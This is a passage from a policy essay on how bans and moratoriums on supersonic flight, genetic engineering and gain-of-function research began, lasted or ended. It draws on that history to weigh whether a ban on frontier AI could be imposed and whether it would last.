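The ban probably did more harm to plans for supersonic business jets than to Concorde. Business jet buyers care less about fuel costs, and many of them want to fly between American cities. Fuel costs and small markets explain most of Concorde's failure, but the ban gave engineers who might have solved the noise problem much less reason to try.

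### Why the ban lasted half a century

The FAA worked on rules for supersonic aircraft several times without changing the ban. In 1990 it proposed noise limits for their take-offs and landings, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic rules. The FAA proposed new noise limits around airports in 2020 but turned to negotiating an international standard instead. The United Nations aviation body does not expect to finish its standard for quiet booms until 2031.

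Before regulators could choose a noise limit, they needed to know how people would react to a quiet boom, and they could only find out by flying a quiet aircraft. Manufacturers had little reason to build one while the ban remained. People in Oklahoma City knew what a boom sounded like, but the ban had few determined opponents because nobody had got used to crossing the country in two hours and then lost the service.

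NASA, which doesn't have to sell aircraft, could break the deadlock. In 2003 it flew a fighter with a reshaped body and reduced the boom by about a third. It then worked with Lockheed Martin on the X-59, a long-nosed research aircraft that should make a quiet thump. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and passed the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, though the boom from an accompanying fighter drowned out any noise it made (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). It reached its target speed and altitude a week later (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). NASA plans to fly it over several communities and ask residents what they heard, much as interviewers did in Oklahoma City. NASA was still training pilots on the aircraft in October, when it announced another pilot's first flight (NASA, 2026).

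The push for repeal came before those results and relied on a different technique. On 10 February 2025 Boom Supersonic, a company that wants to sell supersonic airliners, flew its XB-1 test jet faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The flight used an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 660 miles an hour in the cold air at cruising altitude but about 760 in mild air near the ground. A shock wave therefore speeds up and bends as it descends into warmer air, and if the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns upwards before reaching the ground.

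Without help from the wind, Mach cutoff works only up to about 1.15 times the speed of sound at cruising altitude. At that speed, a distance that an ordinary airliner cruises in five hours would take about three hours and 40 minutes, compared with a little over two hours at Concorde's speed. Pilots also need accurate forecasts of wind and temperature along the route, because a change in either can let the boom reach the ground.

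### The reversal in Washington

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The agency had 180 days to do so, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. It published a proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months late (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). Under the proposal, airlines and other operators could fly at any speed if they showed that the pressure rise on the ground would stay at or below 0.11 psf. They could choose how to show this, subject to the FAA's approval, and would not need permission for each flight.

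The agency still couldn't say how much boom people would tolerate. It therefore proposed a limit of 0.11 psf, a level at which earlier measurements had found only a faint rumble, similar to background street noise. If the X-59's thump exceeds that limit, an airliner built on the same principle would remain banned over land, even if residents hardly noticed the sound. The proposed limit targets the harm much more directly than a speed limit does, but pressure is an imperfect measure of annoyance because a gradual rise in pressure sounds softer than an abrupt one of the same size.

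In Congress, Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill to allow supersonic flight with Sharice Davids, a Kansas Democrat, and Ted Budd of North Carolina introduced a Senate version, according to NBAA, the business-aviation lobby, which supports the bill. A House committee approved it unanimously in December 2025, according to Government Technology's *Bill Authorizing Supersonic Flight Clears U.S. House Committee*. The full House passed it on 24 March 2026. In *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026), Nehls's office presented it as a way to keep up with foreign adversaries. Nehls's office later announced that a Senate committee had approved the bill in July and sent it to the Senate floor.

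The campaign for repeal brought together a company that hoped to profit, politicians worried about foreign competition, and groups that oppose regulation in general. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight* welcomed the FAA's proposal but asked for more flexibility. Environmental and noise groups have signalled opposition, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. They have less to object to than Shurcliff did, since the proposal would not allow the booms that angered people in Oklahoma City.

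The public comment period ended on 17 August 2026, and the rule was still pending later that month, according to DLA Piper (2026). The 1973 ban applies until the FAA finalizes the rule. Even then, manufacturers will need limits for take-off and landing noise, which the agency has left to a second rule. The House bill would set an April 2027 deadline for those limits and require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose booms never reach the ground, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. Such a law would make it harder for a later administration to restore the speed limit, but aircraft that make a quiet thump would still depend on the FAA to raise its noise limit.

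## Genetic engineering and the moratoriums that ended or lasted

Unlike the FAA's supersonic rule, several restrictions on genetic engineering had conditions for ending them, but the results were very different. American biologists stopped some experiments in 1974 and were doing most of them again within two years. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops until they had better rules, but more than twenty years after those rules took effect, European farmers still grow almost none of these crops.

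| Restriction | Who imposed it | What was meant to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Leading researchers, voluntarily | An international meeting and safety rules | Most work resumed by 1976, and officials later relaxed the rules |
| New modified crops in the European Union, from about 1998 | A minority of member governments | Stricter laws on safety and labelling | Approvals resumed in 2004, but hardly any were for growing |
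| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Regulators, then a court | Regulators' approval, then the proof of safety the court wanted | Regulators approved it in 2021 and the court stopped it in 2024 |
| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | Legislatures in many countries | Often nothing; scientists have proposed proof of safety and public agreement | The bans remain |

### The halt that biologists imposed on themselves

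Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign genes, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

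Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other added genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to consider writing safety rules, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

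About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some wanted no rules. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill, which helped focus their attention. The participants agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They kept a ban on a few experiments, such as those with genes from the deadliest microbes.

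In June 1976, NIH turned this into detailed rules with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary tidy laboratory (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks (P4). Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with a random mixture of monkey genes required some of the strictest precautions, because monkey tissue was likely to carry viruses that infect people. The same experiments with frog genes were allowed in a much simpler laboratory.

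The rules did not satisfy everyone. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings that summer where scientists argued against one another. The city council halted the riskier work for three months, then for three more, while a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard the evidence. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra safeguards, and the council made these safeguards law. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and its early, clear rules probably helped.

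Congress considered writing the national rules into law in 1977 but never did, so NIH could change them as evidence came in. Specialists concluded that year that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. Government researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

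This halt could end because it was narrow and the scientists who followed it wanted to resume their work. They had already asked for a meeting and for an agency to write rules, and nobody had to prove that the whole technology was safe. Laboratories could do low-risk experiments first and use the results to judge the next ones, and NIH could loosen a rule without asking Congress. But the scientists were also lucky in their results. If modified bacteria had spread easily among the mice, the same procedure would have led to tighter rules and perhaps another halt.

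Critics complained that the scientists had judged the risks of their own research. The organisers of the Asilomar conference also left biological weapons off the agenda, just as the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme was starting to use genetic engineering.

### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

For most of the 1990s, Europe approved modified crops without much trouble. According to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005), it cleared 18 modified products between October 1991 and October 1998, and only Denmark, Greece and Austria were consistent opponents. But in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU's voting system allowed these five governments to do this without the other ten joining them.

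Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to approve nothing until governments had agreed on and put in place a more rigorous system. It was not set out in any law. The EU adopted a tougher directive in 2001, but approvals did not resume, as *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States* notes. The reluctant governments were still waiting for rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients, which the EU adopted in 2003. In May 2004 the EU approved an insect-resistant maize called Bt-11. *The Transatlantic Conflict over Biotechnology and the Hegemony of Physical Risk* (2022) treats this approval as the real test of whether the moratorium was over. It allowed Europeans to import the maize but not to plant it.

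Charlie Harrison studied the campaign behind the halt to see what AI protesters could learn from it, spending 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveying six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition to modified crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Modified food caused no disaster in those years, but in March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The admission ruined trust in officials who called food safe. Modified crops began arriving at about the same time, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers connected these largely unrelated stories.

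Environmental and consumer groups, farmers and churches joined the campaign. Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention in other ways, such as dressing as superheroes and occupying the offices of Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seed. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British chain, removed modified ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year.

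Some activists destroyed experimental crops, often at night and without telling the press, because they aimed to make trials too expensive. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Courts acquitted many of those caught, and mainstream groups stayed on good terms with the activists. The public seems to have minded this sabotage much less than Just Stop Oil's roadblocks, perhaps because it inconvenienced hardly anyone except the companies and researchers.

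The campaigners also benefited from the way Europe made decisions, because they could win in one country at a time. Several national governments banned crops that the EU had already approved. Companies then faced different rules in each country and began to favour strict common ones. The industry had plenty of money, but shoppers saw no benefit in its products, which mostly helped farmers. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) adds that people thought the companies secretive and aggressive, while the companies thought of their work as humanitarian and did not expect the hostility.

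Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The study's weakness is that the protests, the cattle disease and the hostile press coverage all came at once, so nobody can say how far opinion would have moved without the protesters. It has better evidence on how opinion became policy, because the supermarket decisions and national bans can be dated and tied to particular campaigns. In 2023 Harrison thought the AI movement's main handicap was its lack of political allies, which the European campaign had in several governments. Sanders and Casar have since reduced that handicap. When a reader complained that the study ignored the harm of restricting modified crops, Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated them too heavily.

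### The ban that outlived the moratorium

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. European officials differed on whether a moratorium existed. A US government fact sheet, reprinted by Times Higher Education (2003), quotes the EU's health commissioner saying on 12 May that the moratorium would soon be "history". The next day the trade commissioner spoke of a "so-called 'moratorium'".

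The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had maintained a de facto moratorium from June 1999 to at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The EU had unduly delayed 24 of 27 products, and the national bans lacked proper risk assessments, according to a WTO summary (2006). The ruling concerned procedure and did not declare the crops safe. It changed little, and American diplomats still raise the case every month. In April 2026 they complained that the EU had authorised only two products so far that year (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)).

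European farmers may still plant only one modified crop, a maize called MON810 that produces its own insecticide. Spanish farmers have grown it since 1998, before the halt began. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, calls MON810 obsolete and reports that few companies or universities run field trials, because they doubt they could ever sell the results. The EU's area of MON810 fell from 136,338 hectares in 2016 (Inf'OGM's *EU*, 2017) to 48,225 in 2023, then rose to 70,317 in 2024, nearly all of it in Spain, according to Anses, the French food safety agency. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of modified crops in 2025, about 3,000 times the EU's 2024 area (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, 2026).

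The moratorium therefore ended for imports, but a ban on nearly all cultivation has lasted. Spain's farmers feed their animals large amounts of modified soya from the Americas, while food manufacturers avoid modified ingredients so that they don't have to label them. In 2015 the EU let each country forbid cultivation on its own territory, and Guerrero counts only nine that chose not to. National governments still deadlock over individual products. In summer 2025 two committees of their representatives voted on one product and reached no opinion for or against it, according to a European Parliament (2025) resolution. In such cases the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to decide by itself.

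The EU has relaxed its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were still genetically modified organisms. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, they entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028.

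The new law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced, and they will escape most of the old requirements once officials confirm their status. More heavily altered plants go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and any country can forbid farmers to grow them. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide can't qualify for category 1, however small the change. Bags of category 1 seed will carry a label, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route to market (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

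Six countries voted against the law and three abstained, according to the Council of the EU (2026). One of the six, Slovakia, has asked the EU's highest court to annul it, and a group of German organic plant breeders has sued separately in a lower court (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, argues that the 2018 ruling still holds and that shoppers need a label on the food itself. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said that he feared for people's health and that the law was only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). Slovak farmers grew modified maize as recently as 2016.

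Legislators got this far by keeping the old restriction but exempting some plants from it. That was probably easier than persuading voters that the old rules had been a mistake, but crops made with the older methods remain restricted.

### Golden Rice

White rice contains almost no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes to rice that made the grains produce beta-carotene and turn yellow. They intended to give the technology to poor farmers for free.

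Farmers waited 21 years before the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing, in July 2021. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court, and the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. The judges thought scientists still disagreed about the risks and ordered growing to stop until the government supplied proof of safety. American, Canadian and Australian regulators had already found the rice safe to eat.

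In 2006 the economists Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that Golden Rice would save India about 200,000 healthy years of life annually on cautious assumptions and nearly 1.4 million on optimistic ones. The assumptions differed on how many people would eat the rice, how much beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking, and how well the body would use the rest. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had already lost 1.4 million years of life to about a decade of delay. That is roughly 140,000 a year, less than the 2006 study's cautious estimate, but they assumed that farmers could have had the rice by the early 2000s.

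Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, replied in 2016 that the rice had not been ready. The original version produced very little beta-carotene. In 2005, researchers at the seed company Syngenta made a version with up to 23 times as much, and breeders then spent years crossing it into Asian varieties. By 2014, trials in the Philippines had shown that the leading version yielded less than ordinary rice, and Indian scientists later found that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. Breeders had to switch to another version, and the application that Philippine regulators eventually approved was filed in 2017. Activists wrecked a trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several sites.

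Stone and Glover are convincing about the years before 2014, so protesters shouldn't be blamed for the figure of 1.4 million. But regulation may have made the technical problems worse. Safety studies for each version of a modified plant cost millions, and Potrykus complained that this forced developers to choose one early and drop the rest. If they chose badly, they lost years. The time lost to the regulators' four-year review and the court's order is easier to blame on restriction alone. The Philippines' loss is much smaller than India's, partly because the country has far fewer people. Vitamin A deficiency among its young children had also fallen from about 40% to 15% between 2003 and 2008, without Golden Rice.

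### Human cloning and inherited gene editing

Within days of the news about Dolly, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. His bioethics commission proposed a law against human reproductive cloning that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed one. Almost every member wanted to outlaw cloning babies, but they could not agree on whether to also outlaw cloning embryos for medical research. Many other countries banned reproductive cloning, including Britain in 2001. These bans have lasted with little effort, partly because cloned animals often die young and few people want a cloned child.

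Inherited gene editing could attract many more customers. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the person born can pass the change on to their children. A 1997 European treaty bans it in the countries that ratified it. Ordinary gene therapy, which changes only the patient's own cells, has stayed legal. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment that uses edited cells for sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder.

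The American ban on heritable gene editing is formally temporary, but Congress has kept renewing it since 2015. The ban is a provision in the annual spending law, expiring with each budget, that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. A sunset clause does little to end a ban if renewal takes no effort and nobody in Congress wants to be responsible for letting it expire.

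The same sentence blocks a treatment that few of its supporters had in mind. Some women have faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and may pass on fatal diseases. Doctors can move the parents' DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Britain also bans inherited editing, but in 2015 Parliament made an exception for this technique and let a regulator license each case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born through it.

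In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV, but the edits did not match it. The embryos were healthy and did not need editing, because doctors have simpler ways to prevent infection from a father with HIV. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. China's guidelines had forbidden the experiment but set no serious penalty, and the country later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

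In 2019, the case led 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, to propose a worldwide moratorium on inherited editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave about two years' notice, showed that the benefits justified the risks and found broad agreement among its people. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025, after the five years would have ended, three international gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members include companies that sell ordinary gene therapies and could suffer if the public confused those therapies with inherited editing.

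Investors have begun to fund companies that work on heritable gene editing despite the bans. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing can be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and that the company had looked at countries with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will not try to start a pregnancy unless research shows that editing is safe. A second start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to prevent inherited diseases this way. If either company persuades one government to allow it, parents could travel there, and the bans elsewhere would be much harder to enforce.

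### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research has been stopped and restarted so often that its restrictions are hard to call either brief or lasting. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the virus would escape, or that someone would copy the method. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

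The US government imposed its own halt in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and said the halt would last until it had a policy for judging such experiments. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when a panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts this halt as brief, but the dispute continued. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, and critics said officials defined the risky category too narrowly.

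The COVID-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, revived the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. He suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, and gave them 120 days to do so. They missed the deadline that September. A stricter policy from the Biden administration had been due to take effect the day after Trump's order, but the order told officials to replace it.

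Both federal halts applied to government funding, so a privately funded laboratory could legally continue similar experiments. In his order, Trump also asked officials for a plan to cover private research, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to do so.

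## What these histories can and cannot predict about AI

Nuclear power, supersonic flight and genetic engineering come up in arguments about AI because governments restricted them, so they are a poor guide to how often alarm leads to a ban. Suppose 100 technologies frightened people over the past century and governments blocked ten of them for decades. Someone who studied only those ten would learn a lot about how bans begin and why they last, but might wrongly conclude that most frightening technologies end up banned. Nobody knows the real proportion, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that caused alarm.

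### Warnings that governments ignored

Governments have often acted late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban every kind until 1999. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009, and cigarettes are still legal. Facebook opened in 2004. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from the main social media platforms, while researchers were still arguing about how much harm the platforms do.

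Leaded petrol is an especially useful counterexample because its history includes a moratorium. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead compound that companies had begun adding to petrol. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in 1925 its maker stopped selling it while a federal committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 drivers, mechanics and other workers over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of the research that followed. Barnett worries about temporary halts that never end, but this one ended about 50 years too soon. The United States did not begin phasing out lead until the 1970s, and it ended sales for road vehicles in 1996.

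### Two attempts at a wider sample

The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. The group's catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists three investigated cases and eleven plausible ones that the group has not examined, such as fracking and the use of nuclear explosives in construction.

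Three of the cases investigated are nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Geoengineering could mean spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed even experiments. In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Ethics boards can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames them for a late vaccine.

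These figures measure what society lost, which can be far more than any company gave up. A drug company could not have collected trillions of dollars by finishing its vaccine a month or two earlier. AI companies expect to keep a much larger share of the value they create, so they probably face a stronger temptation.

The catalogue also has the same selection problem as the famous cases, because its compilers search only for technologies that people resisted. Heninger, who investigated the three cases, wrote for AI Impacts that most technologies have faced neither bans nor stifling regulation. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. His list suggests that restraint is more common than people think, because people easily forget technologies that nobody built. But some of those technologies may simply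 have worked badly or cost too much.

A fairer sample would include past alarms regardless of what happened afterwards. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had identified, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. These cases were old enough for later evidence to show which warnings were right. Warnings from scientists at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or activists. That is a reason to listen to Hinton's and Bengio's worries about AI, though Mazur's scientists were mostly assessing existing products, while Hinton and Bengio are also forecasting what future systems will do.

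Harrison made the second attempt, in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. He looked for technologies that resembled AI in the reasons for developing them, such as profit or military value, and the reasons for restraining them, such as fear of catastrophe. He then spent two to four hours on each of six cases and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome. The table gives most of his estimates, in percentage points.

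| Technology | Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Britain adopted stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Geoengineering | Harvard researchers shelved a test flight in Sweden | 30 to 60 |
| Modified crops | Europe stopped approving them in the late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moved towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | Governments passed the first national bans in the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
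| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandoned its weapons programme | 1 to 15 |

These are one person's guesses, and he chose only cases where protesters seemed to have some influence. The study can show that protest sometimes works, but not how often.

### Warning shots and corporate power

Harrison found that protesters usually benefited from a warning shot, an event that made the danger obvious. Opponents of nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima, and campaigners against CFCs could point to the hole in the ozone layer that scientists reported in 1985. But opponents of genetically modified crops and geoengineering succeeded without one. Newspapers covered the Harvard flight as a dispute between the indigenous Saami people and a rich university with money from Bill Gates. Harrison concluded that a story about injustice can attract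 more attention than a calculation of risk.

When a reader asked whether movements had to prepare for such events, Harrison replied that they did, because the groups that took advantage of Europe's food scares had been organising since the 1980s. In 2023 Harrison wrote that AI had not yet had a warning shot comparable to Hiroshima. The incidents of summer 2026 were far smaller, but AI campaigners were similarly lucky with their timing, because they already had organisations and draft bills ready.

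Harrison also concluded that activists can defeat powerful companies. In Germany they helped end nuclear power, although extending the reactors' lives would have earned their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. His other evidence is weaker. He notes that biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, but activists did not stop genetically modified crops from spreading in the United States. Britain's climate targets were promises to cut emissions later and did not close any oil company. DuPont, a large maker of CFCs, supported a treaty against them once it expected to profit from selling substitutes, but AI companies have no obvious substitute for a frontier model.

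Other readers also had objections. One pointed out that most of these technologies were in use before anyone rejected them, whereas it might be too late to correct a dangerous AI system after its first use. Geoengineering is the closest match in that respect, but universities ran the experiments, and Harrison thinks universities give in to public pressure more easily than companies do. Another reader thought AI was more like the railways, because governments consider it vital to competing with other countries and companies could spend tens of billions of dollars defending it. Harrison answered that actual spending on AI lobbying was much lower. A third objected that the original estimates exaggerated the effect of protests by treating each outcome as certain once people had protested, and Harrison revised how he defined the estimates.

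### Whether general technologies always spread

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues by contrast that general-purpose technologies always spread in the end. People use these technologies, such as printing or electricity, across the economy, and they lead to many other inventions. He counts 24 before the present wave, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The Ottoman Empire kept out the printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way.

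Suleyman's list has a selection problem too. Historians call a technology general-purpose after it has spread through the economy, so one that governments stopped early would never qualify. His examples also include some very long delays. If governments held back superintelligence for as long as Japan held back foreign technology, nobody alive today would see it. Harrison adds that individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, while a handful of companies build frontier AI, so governments have fewer developers to monitor.

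A technology can also spread while governments regulate it heavily. People drive cars almost everywhere, but they need licences, and manufacturers have to meet limits on exhaust fumes. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage, which is broad enough to include this kind of regulation. His programme includes using bottlenecks in the chip supply to gain time. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, historians would find his image of technology as an unstoppable wave simplistic.

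Suleyman's history is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban on all AI could last for centuries. It has little bearing on a 20-year ban on superintelligence, or on a rule that requires companies to test frontier models. The journalist Karen Hao goes further, arguing that companies call AI inevitable to close off debate. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes a public database that builds on this argument by listing lawsuits, worker campaigns and other opposition to the industry. But opposition is much more common than successful restriction, so the database can't settle whether AI is inevitable either.

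### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Most academic comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and international control, and only some concern power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. Other countries would probably refuse an AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage. This supports using the analogy as a source of ideas and warnings, but anyone who uses it to predict whether governments will ban AI has to account for several large differences.

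**More than a billion people use AI.** Shoppers saw no benefit in genetically modified crops, and few people flew on Concorde, but voters would notice if they lost their chatbots. That makes a ban on existing products much less likely. Tobacco and petrol also had huge numbers of users, and governments restricted both late. Legislators therefore have a reason to leave current AI alone and restrict only new development.

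**AI is software that people can copy.** Germany could be sure that a closed reactor stayed closed, but no government can collect every copy of a model once its developer has published the files. This makes a complete ban harder and raises the danger of too little restriction, because a mistaken release may be permanent. Fear of such a mistake could also lead governments to restrict models before release. Secrecy offers limited protection. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the American atomic bomb project despite its extreme security.

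**Armed forces want AI.** States are reluctant to give up a military advantage, which makes an international ban harder to achieve. Sweden did abandon its nuclear weapons programme, but partly because its leaders thought a small arsenal would deter few enemies and might draw the country into a war. Boudreaux, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting those weapons. Governments can also restrict civilians and exempt themselves. American fighters kept flying faster than sound after the 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, and the navy kept building reactors while utilities stopped ordering them. If governments did the same with AI, the public could lose useful products while armies continued to build dangerous systems.

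**A few companies supply the most advanced chips.** This difference most helps anyone trying to enforce a ban, because inspectors could track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz includes, thinks that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with nuclear ones if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared early. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium, and a model's finished files can spread without the chips that produced them.

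**AI improves within months.** In the short run, this makes too little restriction more likely. Opponents of nuclear power had years to fight a single plant, but a company can train and release several AI models before a legislature passes one bill. A reader of Heninger's essay for AI Impacts added that AI companies can earn their money back much sooner than reactor builders could, which makes politicians less willing to support strict rules. Once a law requires approval before release, though, fast progress makes too much restriction more likely, because a model can become obsolete before a slow review ends.

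**AI companies are rich and politically active.** In 2023, Harrison valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at $5 billion, and took some comfort that both were worth far less than the big oil companies. Both are now worth far more, and political funds such as Leading the Future support the industry. The money pushes against restriction, but less strongly than it would if Anthropic's leaders and OpenAI's president wanted the same rules. Utilities and reactor makers had no comparable split over whether the government should be able to block their product.

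On balance, these differences make a lasting ban on all AI less likely than the three histories suggest. They reduce the chance of a ban on new frontier models much less, because those models have few makers, need scarce chips and have no users yet.

### Whether a ban is possible and whether it would be a mistake

Whether a government can ban a technology is a separate question from whether it should. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite rules on everything from reactors to hairdressing as proof that governments can restrict almost anything, though they think many of those rules do harm. They think it would be absurd to use that power on medicine and energy but not on superintelligence. People who believe nuclear regulation was a disaster can therefore accept it as evidence that an AI ban is possible and still disagree about whether one would be wise.

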